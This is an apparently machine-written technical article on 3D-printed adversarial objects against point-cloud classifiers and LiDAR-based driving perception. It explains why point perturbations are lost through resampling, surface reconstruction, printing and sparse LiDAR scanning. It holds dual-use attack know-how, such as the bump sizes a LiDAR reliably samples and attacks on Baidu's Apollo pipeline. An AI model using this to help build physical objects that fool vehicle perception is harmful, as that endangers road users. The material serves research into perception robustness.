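# 3D-printed adversarial objects and the loss of point-cloud perturbations under LiDAR resampling

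## Point clouds, LiDAR and adversarial objects

A 3D-printed adversarial object has a shape computed to make a neural network misread a 3D scan of it, for example by labeling a bottle as a sofa or failing to report a box on the road. The idea comes from work on images, where barely noticeable pixel changes can make a network give a wrong label. In 3D, the input is usually a point cloud, a set of coordinates $(x, y, z)$ that a sensor or program has sampled from surfaces. An adversarial perturbation of a point cloud is a change to those coordinates computed to make a model give a wrong output.

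Point-cloud attacks work very well on a computer. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, the first extensive study of such attacks, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) reported a 100% success rate for shifting existing points. But they fed the shifted points straight to the network. An attacker who can only put an object in front of a sensor can't do that, because the sensor produces its own points by measuring the object's surface. The attack therefore has to be built into the surface, which causes most of the difficulty in this field.

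### How a LiDAR produces points

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time $\Delta t$, the surface is at range $r = c\,\Delta t/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. For a wall 10 metres away, the delay is about 67 billionths of a second.

The sensor does not measure direction. Its scanning mechanism sets the horizontal angle $\theta$ and the vertical angle $\phi$ of each beam in advance, and the three numbers together give a position. *PRI-Net* (2026), a paper on locating drones, writes the conversion as

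$$x = r\cos\phi\cos\theta, \qquad y = r\cos\phi\sin\theta, \qquad z = r\sin\phi.$$

Only $r$ depends on the object, so reshaping the object can move a point nearer or farther along its beam but not sideways off it. The point marks the first surface that the beam meets, so whatever lies behind that surface contributes nothing. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that an attacker cannot move the points freely, because they are intersections of beams and surfaces, and that changing the shape in one place may shift several points together.

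The Velodyne HDL-32, a rotating sensor that *AdaSplats* (2022) simulates, has 32 lasers at different vertical angles. Each fires 1,800 pulses per turn, for a total of 57,600. *Lisco* (2017) points out that a scan can hold fewer points because some pulses hit nothing. An object receives only the pulses whose paths cross it, and their density on its surface falls with the square of the range.

Some newer sensors emit a continuous, frequency-modulated laser wave instead of timed pulses. The sensors used for the *AevaScenes* (2026) dataset work this way and measure each point's range and its speed towards or away from the sensor. They still record a stationary printed object as one range per beam direction, as pulsed sensors do.

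### Meshes and the ModelNet40 benchmark

A 3D printer cannot work from a point cloud, because a list of points does not specify the surface between them. It needs a mesh, a surface made of triangles that share corner points, called vertices. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) represents a mesh as a pair $M = (V, F)$, where $V$ lists the coordinates of the vertices and $F$ lists which three vertices form each triangle.

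A program can easily convert a mesh to a point cloud by picking random points on the triangles, with proportionally more on larger triangles. The reverse process, called surface reconstruction, infers the triangles from the points, and different programs infer different triangles. Resampling means taking a new set of points from a surface, whether with a program, a 3D scanner or a LiDAR. Two samples of the same mesh will have almost no points in common, but a useful model should still give both the same label.

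Most experiments on printed adversarial objects start from ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 categories such as airplane, bottle, chair and toilet. The standard split has 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers commonly sample 1,024 points from each model's surface and scale them to fit a sphere of radius 1, so a shift of 0.1 is 5% of the sphere's diameter. These point clouds cover all sides of the object, whereas a LiDAR sensor cannot capture every side from a single position.

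### Classifiers, detectors and PointNet

A classifier receives the points of one object and labels it. A detector receives a whole scene and has to find the objects as well as label them. An attack on a classifier therefore succeeds when it causes a wrong label, while an attack on a detector may only need to make it miss the object.

Detectors also tend to run more processing steps before and after the neural network. In Apollo, Baidu's driving platform, software first discards points outside the region of interest, sorts the rest into vertical cells, and summarises each cell by eight features, including heights, echo strength and the number of points. A neural network processes this grid, and further steps group cells into obstacles and draw boxes around them. Cao and colleagues attacked this whole pipeline. Most early attacks with printed objects were on classifiers, which are much simpler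 than detectors, and the target was usually PointNet.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed a network that takes raw points as input. A point cloud has no natural order, so the output must not depend on which point comes first. Their solution has two steps. The network applies the same function $h$ to every point, turning each into a list of $K$ numbers. Then, for each position $k$ in the list, it keeps only the largest value that any point produced:

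$$u_k = \max_{i=1,\dots,n} h_k(x_i), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

This step is max pooling. The remaining layers compute the class scores from the vector $u$ alone. On ModelNet40, a basic version of the network reached 87.1% accuracy with max pooling and 83.8% with averaging. The full version reached 89.2%.

Taking a maximum lets an attacker change a feature substantially by moving a single point. Suppose a feature measures height, 1,023 of the 1,024 points lie below 0.4, and the remaining point is at 0.5. The feature equals 0.5. Moving that point up to 0.9 raises the feature to 0.9, whereas an average over all the points would rise by less than 0.0004. The change is also easy to lose, because the feature drops back if a fresh sample of the surface has no point at that spot.

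Qi and colleagues proved a general form of this. For any input cloud, a critical set of at most $K$ points determines the output, and removing any of the other points does not change it. With $K = 1{,}024$ and 1,024 input points, the bound is weak because every point could supply one maximum. In their experiments, though, deleting half the points reduced accuracy by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which to delete. Their figures show that the critical points form a rough skeleton of the object.

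PointNet can tolerate random damage well and still be vulnerable to an attack with a 100% success rate. Random deletion rarely removes every point near an important spot, while an optimiser can search for exactly the movements that change the maxima.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Nearly all of these attacks share one template. The attacker has a cloud $x$ that the model labels correctly and wants a cloud $x'$, close to $x$, that the model assigns to a chosen wrong class $t$. This is a targeted attack, which counts as a success only if the model outputs that class. Xiang and colleagues turned the search into

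$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') + \lambda\, D(x, x'),$$

where $f$ is a misclassification loss, $D$ measures how far the new cloud has strayed from the old one, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the trade between them. Their loss is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big),$$

with $Z_i$ the score that the model gives to class $i$. It is positive while some other class outscores the target and zero from the moment the target draws level. Minimising the sum by following gradients requires the model's internal parameters, which makes the attack white-box. A black-box attacker lacks that access and has to work from the model's outputs or from a substitute model.

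Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, objected that this loss stops driving the optimisation too early. They used a loss that keeps falling as the target's probability rises, so the optimiser continues towards a more confident error. They also set the penalty weight automatically, running the search ten times and adjusting the weight after each run.

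The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. Which attempts are counted may differ between papers, so the denominator is worth checking in each one. Wen and colleagues, for example, counted only objects that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

The penalty $D$ decides what "close" means. If each shifted point has a known original, the attacker can add up the individual shifts. If points have no such partners, for instance because the attack adds new ones, two other measures are common. The Chamfer distance takes each point of one cloud, finds the nearest point of the other, squares the gap and averages; then it does the same in the opposite direction and adds the two averages:

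$$D_{\text{Chamfer}}(P', P) = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p' - p\|^2 \; + \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p \in P} \min_{p' \in P'} \|p - p'\|^2.$$

The Hausdorff distance, in the one-sided form usual in this literature, keeps only the worst case, the adversarial point that lies farthest from the original cloud:

$$D_{\text{Hausdorff}}(P', P) = \max_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p' - p\|^2.$$

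Hausdorff and Chamfer distance treat a stray point very differently. If one point in a cloud of 1,024 is moved until it is 0.3 from its nearest original neighbour, the Hausdorff distance, using squared distances, is 0.09. The Chamfer distance, also squared, is only about 0.00009, roughly what it would be if every point had drifted by 0.007. An attack with only a Chamfer penalty can therefore leave a few spikes while barely increasing that penalty, and a few spikes may be enough to fool a max-pooling network. Wen and colleagues added a Hausdorff term for this reason.

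Neither measure checks whether the shifted points could lie on a buildable surface. Xiang and colleagues called it an open question how to create their scattered added points physically, and Cao and colleagues later raised the same doubt about the attacks in general.

### The printed turtle

The first 3D-printed adversarial objects targeted image classifiers rather than point clouds. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) printed a turtle that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle. The attack changed only the colours on the turtle's shell and skin, not its shape.

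Their problem was that a perturbation computed for one picture usually stops working when the camera moves. They answered it with expectation over transformation, which means optimising the attack for its average effect over many conditions instead of for a single view. Let $T$ be a distribution of transformations, each draw $t$ being one combination of rotation, camera distance, lighting and so on. With $x$ now standing for the colour pattern and $y^*$ for the target class, the attacker solves

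$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

This objective uses the same template with the sign reversed, so it is a reward for the wrong label minus a weighted distance. Both terms are now averages over the transformed inputs the classifier receives. In practice, a program renders the object under 40 random conditions at a time, follows the average gradient, replaces some of the renderings and repeats.

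In simulation, 200 coloured objects produced the target label in 83.4% of random views on average. Athalye and colleagues then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, its target, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso", its target, in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. Two objects are a small sample, and the photographers chose the viewpoints by walking around, but the classifier labelled the unmodified prints correctly every time, so the colouring caused the errors.

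Two of their observations also apply to shape attacks. The printer reproduced colours badly, so they treated colour error as another random transformation in $T$. They also found that covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and they had no guarantees for conditions outside the range they chose.

The turtle's colours would achieve little against a LiDAR. Paint doesn't move the surface, so each echo returns at the same time and the coordinates stay the same. A classifier that receives only $x$, $y$ and $z$ therefore gets no information about the paint. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR perception, lists the inability to capture colour or texture among the sensor's limitations. However, a LiDAR also records the echo strength for each point, which a surface finish could alter and which some detectors,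 including Apollo's, use as an input. Cao and colleagues thought it unclear how methods designed for natural light would adapt to an invisible laser.

That leaves only the object's shape to alter. Expectation over transformation still applies, but its transformation step must resample the surface instead of rendering a picture. The program can scatter points over a mesh or use ray casting, which simulates a LiDAR by finding where each beam first meets a surface.

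### From perturbed points to a print, and four tests

In the full route from a digital attack to a physical one, which Wen and colleagues followed, the attacker perturbs a point cloud, reconstructs a mesh from it and prints the mesh. The print is then scanned, and the new points go to the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, and later Miao and colleagues skipped the reconstruction. They started from a mesh, kept its triangles and moved only the vertices.

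Papers have used the word "physical" for tests that measure the success rate at quite different stages. Zhang and colleagues call a test "pseudo physical" when a program samples points from the adversarial mesh, and "real physical" when a 3D scanner scans a printed object. Neither test uses a vehicle's LiDAR. Naming each test by where its points come from is safer.

| Test | Source of the points that reach the model | What remains untested |
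|---|---|---|
| Digital | The attacker's own perturbed points | Surface, print and sensor |
| Resampling | A program that draws new points from the adversarial mesh | Print and sensor |
| Scanner | A close-range 3D scanner reading the printed object | Distance and the sparse beams of a vehicle's sensor |
| LiDAR | A LiDAR of the kind used on vehicles, reading the printed object | Positions and scenes outside the trial |

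Ray casting in a simulator counts as a resampling test because a program still computes the points. It is a harder test than sampling points evenly over the whole mesh.

Success rates from different rows are not directly comparable because the tests differ both in difficulty and in how their objects were selected. Printing is slow, so researchers print only a few selected objects. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier groups chose theirs from meshes that had already fooled the classifier in the resampling test. Suppose 10% of meshes pass that test and 70% of the printed ones then pass the scanner test. An attacker starting with a new object would succeed about 7% of the time, not 70%.

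## What is lost when a point cloud becomes a printed object

The point-shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues treats a point cloud as a list of unrelated points. Each of the $n$ points receives its own offset,

$$x_i' = x_i + \delta_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

and the penalty is the combined size of the offsets,

$$D = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\delta_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This penalty depends only on the lengths of the offsets. Two neighbouring points that each move by 0.02 receive the same penalty whether they rise together or move in opposite directions through the surface. A buildable surface needs neighbouring points to move in roughly the same way, but the objective has no term that encourages this, so the shifted points may or may not lie on a plausible surface.

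Xiang's group attacked 25 test objects from each of ModelNet40's ten largest classes, trying to get each object misclassified as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 2,250 attempts. With every cloud scaled to a radius of 1, the square root of the summed squared displacements averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.47 for the hardest. An even spread over 1,024 points would have moved each point by less than 0.01. Instead, about 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others by no more than 0.03. These figures imply that about a fifth of the points account for at least three quarters of the total squared displacement.

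Wen and colleagues later showed that the attack depends heavily on the few points that stray farthest. Before passing each cloud to PointNet, they deleted the 1% of points farthest from their neighbours, about ten points per cloud. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 1.42%. The test was digital, but any later step that drops or flattens isolated points is likely to weaken the attack similarly.

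The shifted clouds were also specific to one trained network. A second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, mislabelled only 5.5% of them, and two related networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN, mislabelled 3.9% and 1.9%. An attacker who managed to print one of these clouds would still need the victim to be running the network it was computed for.

The same paper's other attacks, which add points instead of shifting them, are even further from a printable object. Some added points were 0.42 from the original surface with a Chamfer penalty and 0.18 with a Hausdorff penalty, and a printer cannot make plastic float in the air. Xiang and colleagues also tried adding compact clusters of points or miniature airplanes near the object. Attacks with three clusters succeeded 99.3% of the time and those with three airplanes 97.3%, again in digital tests. They imagined the airplanes as small drones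 hovering around the target. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, considered such detached pieces unrealistic when the task is to classify a single object, and required their own additions to start from its surface.

### Movement along the surface and away from it

A perturbation can move a point along the original surface or off it, and these two kinds of shift affect the printed object very differently. According to Wen and colleagues, a perturbed cloud can be a new sampling of the old shape, a sampling of a deformed shape, or a mixture.

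To separate the two, let $n$ now stand for the unit normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at the original point. Any offset $\delta$ splits into

$$\delta_\perp = \langle \delta, n\rangle\, n, \qquad \delta_\parallel = \delta - \delta_\perp, \qquad \|\delta\|^2 = \|\delta_\perp\|^2 + \|\delta_\parallel\|^2.$$

A bare point cloud has no normals, so a program has to estimate them. Wen and colleagues estimate the normal at a point by taking its 16 nearest neighbours and finding the direction in which their positions vary least. If the neighbours lie roughly on a plane, that direction is perpendicular to it.

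The part along the surface, $\delta_\parallel$, only rearranges the samples. It doesn't change the object's shape, so the print is the same, and a scanner that takes new samples cannot recover the arrangement. Only the perpendicular part, $\delta_\perp$, changes the shape. Suppose an attack moves a point 1.5 cm along the surface and 0.5 cm outward. The squared displacement is $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$ square centimetres, of which the outward part contributes 0.25. The surface therefore keeps 10% of the squared displacement, or about 32% of the length. For an offset in a random direction, it would keep a third of the squared displacement on average.

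These percentages measure geometry and are weak evidence of success rates. An attack might lose 90% of its squared displacement and still work if the remaining 10% is what changes the network's features, or lose very little and fail.

Some attacks only move points along the object's surface, and resampling removes that change entirely. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs that projects every shifted point back onto the original surface, so that only the distribution of points changes. The change is very hard to see, and a print of the result would be identical to a print of the untouched object. Wen and colleagues note that the projection lowers the success rate even in digital tests. Liu's group then relaxed the rule and let points end up within a small distance $\tau$ of the surface. They measured this distance from the surface instead of from the original points, so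 sliding along the surface doesn't count toward the limit. This makes sense for hiding the change from a human viewer, but it doesn't suit an attacker who wants to print the object, because it limits only the movement that changes the printed shape. Wen's group later did the reverse and kept only the movement perpendicular to the surface at each step of the optimisation.

The split is exact only on a flat surface. On a bottle with a radius of 4 cm, moving a point 1.5 cm in a straight line along the tangent also lifts it about 0.27 cm off the glass. The edge of a table has no single perpendicular direction. The approximation is still good for displacements that are small compared with the radius of the object's curves.

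Even the perpendicular part can disappear if it belongs to one point alone. Suppose a closed mesh has one vertex per original point and triangles of similar size, and a single vertex stands at height $h$ above its neighbours. About six triangles meet at a typical vertex, and the mesh has about twice as many triangles as vertices, so this low bump covers about $3/n$ of the surface of an $n$-vertex mesh. A fresh sample of $n$ points will put about three on it. But the height falls linearly from the peak, so only 1% of the bump's area lies above $0.9h$. The chance that any new point lands there is about 3%, compared with about 53% for landing above half the height. PointNet's features depend on maxima, so losing the top of a peak can matter a great deal. A wide bump with many raised vertices doesn't have this problem, because most samples that land on it are near its full height.

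### Why reconstruction flattens some shifts and roughens others

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Surface Reconstruction from Point Clouds*, call reconstruction an ill-posed problem, because infinitely many surfaces fit any finite set of points. A reconstruction program therefore needs some preference among them. Their survey writes the general form as

$$\min_{S}\; L(S; P) + \lambda R(S),$$

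where $L$ measures how badly the surface $S$ fits the points $P$, and $R$ penalises surfaces that look unlikely, for example because they are rough. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. Independent adversarial shifts look much like measurement error, which is what $R$ is there to suppress. If $R$ is strong, the attack gets smoothed away. If it is weak, the program takes every shift literally.

A plain average is a simple example of smoothing. Suppose a program places the surface at the mean height of 16 neighbouring points, and one of them rises by 2 cm while the other 15 stay still. The mean rises by only $2/16$, or about 0.13 cm, so nearly all of the spike is lost. If all 16 points had risen by 0.5 cm, the mean would have risen by the full 0.5 cm, even though each point moved only a quarter as far as the spike. Real programs use more elaborate weights, but they also preserve shared movement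 better than isolated movement.

A program that makes the surface pass through every point has the opposite problem. A displacement that is almost invisible in the point cloud can make a smooth surface jagged. On a sphere of radius 1, 1,024 evenly spread points are about 0.11 apart, and raising one of them by 0.03 tilts the adjoining triangles by roughly 15 degrees. With 10,000 points, the spacing shrinks to about 0.035 and the same shift tilts them by 40 degrees. Using more points therefore makes the problem worse unless neighbouring points move together.

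Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with meshes rebuilt from two earlier point-cloud attacks. Shifts that look small in the clouds become heavy surface noise in the meshes. They blame this noise for the loss of the adversarial effect and for making the meshes hard to print. Their evidence for this explanation is pictures rather than measurements, but the geometry supports it.

A surface can cross itself when a program keeps a fixed list of triangles and moves only their corners, because two close neighbours can pass each other and fold the triangles between them. A small shift can be enough, since random samples contain many pairs of points much closer together than the average spacing. Zhang and colleagues found folds and stray vertices when they perturbed meshes directly, and added smoothness penalties to prevent them.

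#### Alpha shapes

Liu and colleagues built their meshes with alpha shapes, a method that follows the points closely. It first builds a Delaunay triangulation, which fills the cloud with tetrahedra whose corners are the points. It then discards every tetrahedron for which the sphere through its corners has a radius larger than a chosen value $\alpha$. The outer faces of the remaining tetrahedra form the surface. These triangles never cross, but their corners are the input points, so bad points are not averaged out. A large $\alpha$ fills in real hollows, such as the space between chair legs, and a small one leaves holes.

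Liu's group used this in an attack. At each step, the optimiser shifts the points, rebuilds the alpha shape and spreads some of the points evenly over it again. This is meant to produce continuous deformations without stray points, which the group expected to survive scanning better than many tiny shifts. However, they tested the attack only digitally. The procedure also resamples only the points that affect the network least and leaves the most influential ones where the optimiser put them. A scanner would replace all the points, so the procedure alters the optimised points less than a full resampling test would.

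#### Poisson reconstruction

Screened Poisson reconstruction needs a position and a normal for each point. *Points2Surf* (Erler et al., 2020) describes it as solving for a function over the whole space that is zero at the points and whose gradient there matches the normals. The surface is where the function equals zero. Because one function has to fit all the points and normals at once, a single stray point has limited influence. According to *Points2Surf*, the method tends to produce over-smooth shapes and can close real holes and tunnels when the scan is noisy or uneven. It also deteriorates when the normals are wrong, and an attack that disturbs the points also disturbs the normals estimated from them.

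#### Points2Surf

Wen and colleagues turned their adversarial point clouds into meshes using *Points2Surf*, a neural network trained to reconstruct surfaces. For any location in space, the network estimates the distance to the nearest surface and whether the location is inside or outside the object. It bases the distance mainly on the 300 nearest points and the inside-or-outside decision on about 1,000 points from the whole object. Marching cubes, a standard algorithm, then evaluates a grid of locations and draws the surface where inside changes to outside.

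In a cloud of 1,024 points, 300 neighbours make up 29% of the object, too large a share to be considered local. They make up only 3% of the 10,000-point clouds that Wen and colleagues prepared for their printing work. Erler and colleagues found that increasing the neighbourhood from 300 to 1,200 points raised the reconstruction error about fourfold on average, because local detail was lost. Cutting it to 75 points raised the error by only 7%. The method can also produce inconsistent results for neighbouring patches, which leaves bumps on the surface, and it sometimes creates small false holes or connections, so even an unmodified object would come out slightly changed.

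#### How large the errors are

Huang and colleagues compared these approaches on 22 synthetic objects, simulating a perfect scan and several kinds of bad ones. The table shows some of their results. The error is a Chamfer distance multiplied by 10,000, so lower is better. Normal agreement measures how well the surface directions match the original, with 100 being a perfect match. Greedy Delaunay builds its surface from the same kind of triangulation as alpha shapes, which were not tested. Ball pivoting also joins the input points into triangles, but limits their size. RIMLS fits smooth local surfaces.

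| Method | Error, perfect scan | Error, noisy points | Error, stray points | Normal agreement, perfect scan | Normal agreement, noisy points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened Poisson | 14.47 | 16.05 | 14.71 | 98.58 | 97.03 |
| Greedy Delaunay | 14.24 | 18.20 | 123.19 | 98.57 | 87.58 |
| Ball pivoting | 14.89 | 18.58 | 14.66 | 98.37 | 91.68 |
| RIMLS | 15.73 | 17.17 | 126.40 | 98.19 | 95.23 |
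| Points2Surf | 17.18 | 18.48 | 83.91 | 95.24 | 94.62 |

Noise barely changes where the surfaces lie, but the roughening described above considerably changes the direction they face for the two methods that join up the input points. The direction changes much less with Screened Poisson.

Stray points divide the methods differently. Screened Poisson and ball pivoting are almost unaffected, while the error of greedy Delaunay grows almost ninefold. RIMLS fails badly even though it smooths. Ball pivoting joins points, but its limits on triangle size exclude the strays. "Smoothing" and "point-following" are therefore useful names for two kinds of failure, but an attacker can't tell from a program's name which one will occur. All of these results come after a cleaning step that removed extreme outliers and reduced the noise. They are also only a guide because the disturbances were random, whereas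 an attacker chooses shifts to affect a network.

The two papers report opposite results for Points2Surf and screened Poisson. Erler and colleagues found that the error of screened Poisson was on average 1.3 times that of Points2Surf. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, screened Poisson does better in every column above. The test objects, cleaning steps and estimated normals differed, and any of these could explain the reversal. For an attack, the lowest average error is a doubtful criterion, because a program can reproduce the object almost perfectly and still erase the one detail that caused the wrong label.

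### What the printer adds

A mesh has to be closed before it can be printed, because the surface must define which side to fill with material. Many ordinary 3D models have gaps, and Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using Manifold40, a version of ModelNet40 in which every shape is closed. Reconstruction can open new gaps. In tests by Huang and colleagues, most programs left a hole where points were missing, and those that filled it often produced the wrong shape. Repairing a mesh before printing therefore changes it in ways that the attacker's optimisation did not include.

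Walls also need a minimum thickness. If a chair is 1 m tall with a seat 2 cm thick, the seat is 2 mm thick at one-tenth scale, which most printers can manage. At one-fortieth scale it is 0.5 mm, about the width of a single line of plastic from a common desktop printer. Moving points inward makes walls thinner still. On an object with a radius of 5 cm, a shift of 0.03 times the radius is 1.5 mm, which would leave only 0.5 mm of the 2 mm seat. One of the attacks by Liu and colleagues adds "sticks" to an object as line segments, which have no thickness at all. They would have to be made into rods for printing, which would have a different shape from the segments given to the network.

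Printers build in layers, commonly 0.05 to 0.3 mm high, so sloping surfaces come out as small staircases. If the surface normal makes an angle $\theta$ with the vertical, layers of height $h$ leave steps about $h\,|\cos\theta|$ deep. A vertical wall has none, and a gently sloping top has steps nearly as deep as the layer height.

Plastics and resins shrink as they cool or harden. Uniform shrinkage hardly affects a classifier that rescales every point cloud to a radius of 1, but uneven shrinkage warps the object in a way that rescaling doesn't correct.

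Layer steps have a fixed size in millimetres, while adversarial displacements and shrinkage grow with the size of the print. The next table compares these effects for a small and a large object, with size measured from the centre to the farthest point. It assumes a layer height of 0.2 mm and uneven shrinkage of 0.5%, which are round numbers for illustration and not the specification of any machine.

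| Quantity | Share of radius | Radius 5 cm | Radius 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift that about 80% of points stay below (Xiang and colleagues) | 0.005 | 0.25 mm | 1 mm |
| Upper range for most other points (Xiang and colleagues) | 0.03 | 1.5 mm | 6 mm |
| Largest vertex shift allowed by Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 | 5 mm | 20 mm |
| Deepest layer step, 0.2 mm layers | varies | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Uneven shrinkage of 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.25 mm | 1 mm |

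On the small print, most points shift by about the size of the layer steps, so the steps would hide the shifts. On the large print, the shifts would be larger relative to the steps, but uneven shrinkage would still be about as large as the shifts, because both grow in proportion to the object's size. Shifts of 0.03 are clearly larger than both errors at either size, and shifts of 0.1 are many times larger. These comparisons favor the point-cloud attack, because they use each point's full displacement, while only the part perpendicular to the surface changes the printed shape.

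Printing at a larger scale can introduce alignment errors. An object with a radius of 20 cm can be 40 cm across, which is too big for many desktop printers, so it has to be printed in parts and joined. A 1 mm mismatch at a joint is 0.005 of the radius, and it shifts a whole section of the object. Resampling reproduces this shift, whereas it partly averages out surface roughness.

The final close-range scan is usually a smaller concern. Huang and colleagues scanned 20 real objects with two machines whose stated precisions, 0.1 mm and 0.005 mm, were finer than the layer steps assumed here. They needed about 40 views per object with the coarser machine and 20 with the finer one, and then had to align them. Poor alignment can thicken a wall in the reconstruction or turn one layer into several, so the total error can exceed the scanner's stated precision.

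Printing accuracy matters most for small objects, thin parts and attacks that depend on fine detail. It matters little for a broad bump several millimetres high, and an attacker can compensate for the remaining error by including random errors in the optimisation, as Athalye's group did for inaccurate colour reproduction. Attacks that shift points independently are damaged mostly before printing, during reconstruction and resampling. Wen and colleagues lost the majority of their attacks at this stage, but most of the successful meshes they chose to print still fooled the classifier after scanning.

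## What is lost when a LiDAR scans the object

Even if a print keeps its adversarial shape, a vehicle's LiDAR records very few points from a small object, and the number depends on the sensor. The most common sensor in this literature is Velodyne's HDL-64E, which rotates and has 64 lasers. Cao and colleagues used one to scan their printed object as they drove past, and Apollo's *Installation guide of Velodyne HDL64E-S3* specifies it for Baidu's platform. The HDL-64E also recorded KITTI, a public driving dataset on which many researchers train and test detectors. According to *Precise Synthetic Image and LiDAR (PreSIL) Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2019), the sensor turned ten times a second during those recordings.

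### How many points land on the object

Cao and colleagues simulated the sensor with about 2,000 horizontal angles per turn, or one every 0.18°. Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual* (2011) gives almost the same figure, 0.1728° at ten turns a second. The 64 lasers cover 26.8° vertically, an average of one beam every 0.42°, but the upper 32 are a third of a degree apart and the lower 32 are half a degree apart.

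At range $r$, two beams separated by a small angle $\Delta$ (in radians) are about $r\Delta$ apart. A flat surface of area $A$ that faces the sensor therefore receives about

$$N \approx \frac{A}{r^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\phi}$$

points, where $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\phi$ are the horizontal and vertical spacing. At 10 m, the averages put samples 3.1 cm apart horizontally and 7.3 cm vertically, so there is one point for every 23 square centimetres. The face of a 50 cm box gets about 110 points. At 20 m, both spacings double and the same face gets about 27.

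The uneven layout changes these counts a little. Apollo's guide recommends mounting the sensor at least 1.8 m above the ground. From 1.8 m, the front of a 50 cm box on the road 10 m away lies between 7.4° and 10.2° below the horizontal, where the upper block of lasers ends and the lower one begins. Six rows of beams hit the front and produce about 100 points. At 20 m, the whole box lies within the finer upper block, and four rows produce about 33 points. Raising or lowering the sensor slightly can add or remove a row, which at 20 m is a quarter of the total.

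A ModelNet40 classifier usually gets 1,024 points, which would come to about 170 per face if spread over a 50 cm cube. At 10 m, the LiDAR samples the front face at roughly two-thirds of that density, but the larger loss comes from the faces it can't reach at all. At 20 m, low density becomes a serious problem too.

### Detail finer than the spacing

Suppose a bump is $w$ wide and $h$ tall, both smaller than the spacing, and the beams fall on the object at a random offset. The chance that the centre of a beam hits the bump is its share of one grid cell:

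$$p = \frac{w\,h}{r^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\phi}.$$

For a bump 1 cm square, $p$ is $1/23$, or about 4%, at 10 m and about 1% at 20 m. If an attack relied on twenty such bumps, a scan from 10 m would sample fewer than one of them on average. For at least one hit to be guaranteed, a bump must be at least 3.1 cm wide and 7.3 cm tall at 10 m, and twice as wide and twice as tall at 20 m.

Missing a detail is not the only possible error. Regular sampling can also turn fine detail into coarse detail that isn't there, an effect called aliasing. If a surface has vertical ridges with a period $\lambda$ and the samples are $s$ apart, with $s$ close to $\lambda$, the samples trace a wave with the period

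$$\lambda' = \frac{1}{\left|\,1/s - 1/\lambda\,\right|}.$$

Suppose a flat board facing the sensor has ridges 3.5 cm apart. At 10 m, where $s$ is 3.14 cm, the scan shows a gentle wave about 30 cm long. At 9 m, where $s$ is 2.83 cm, the wave is about 15 cm long. Because the board's apparent shape changes with distance, a perturbation computed for the wave at 10 m may do nothing when the car is a metre closer.

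Much smaller movements also change the samples. At 10 m, sliding the object 1.5 cm sideways or turning the car by 0.09° makes the beams land in the gaps between their old positions on the object. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers a metre between two scans. Even a parked car may not repeat its pattern, because the HDL-64E fires at the same rate whatever its rotation speed, and Velodyne's specifications don't guarantee that it fires at the same angles on each turn. An attacker can't choose the offset, so they need expectation over transformation to find a shape that works for most offsets.

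### The width of a beam

Real LiDAR beams spread with distance, although the discussion so far has treated them as lines without thickness, as ray casting usually does. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (2020) gives the HDL-64E a divergence of 2 milliradians, which makes a spot about 2 cm across at 10 m and 4 cm at 20 m. For the VLP-16, a smaller Velodyne sensor, *SurfFill* (Strobel, Innmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a spot of 40 by 25 mm at 10 m.

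A wide beam is more likely than a narrow one to hit a small bump. With a round spot 2 cm across, part of the light lands on the 1 cm bump about 35% of the time at 10 m, compared with 4% for a beam with no width. But most of the light then lands beside the bump. *Sub-Footprint Effect Correction in FW-LiDAR Point Clouds via Intra-Footprint Target Unmixing* (2026) describes the usual model, in which brightness follows a bell curve across the spot and the stated width is measured where brightness has fallen to about 14% of its peak. Under that model, an HDL-64E beam centred exactly on the bump would put about 47% of its light there at 10 m and 15% at 20 m.

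When a beam hits both a bump and the surface around it, the sensor can't separate the two reflections. Its pulse lasts 5 nanoseconds and is therefore 1.5 m long, so reflections from surfaces 1 cm apart overlap almost completely. If the measured range is roughly the average of the two distances, weighted by how much light each surface returns, a bump 1 cm high shortens it by less than 0.5 cm at 10 m and by about 0.15 cm at 20 m. The shift at 20 m is smaller than the 0.2 cm steps in which the sensor's data format records distance. Small bumps therefore disappear because most beams miss them and the rest measure only part of their height.

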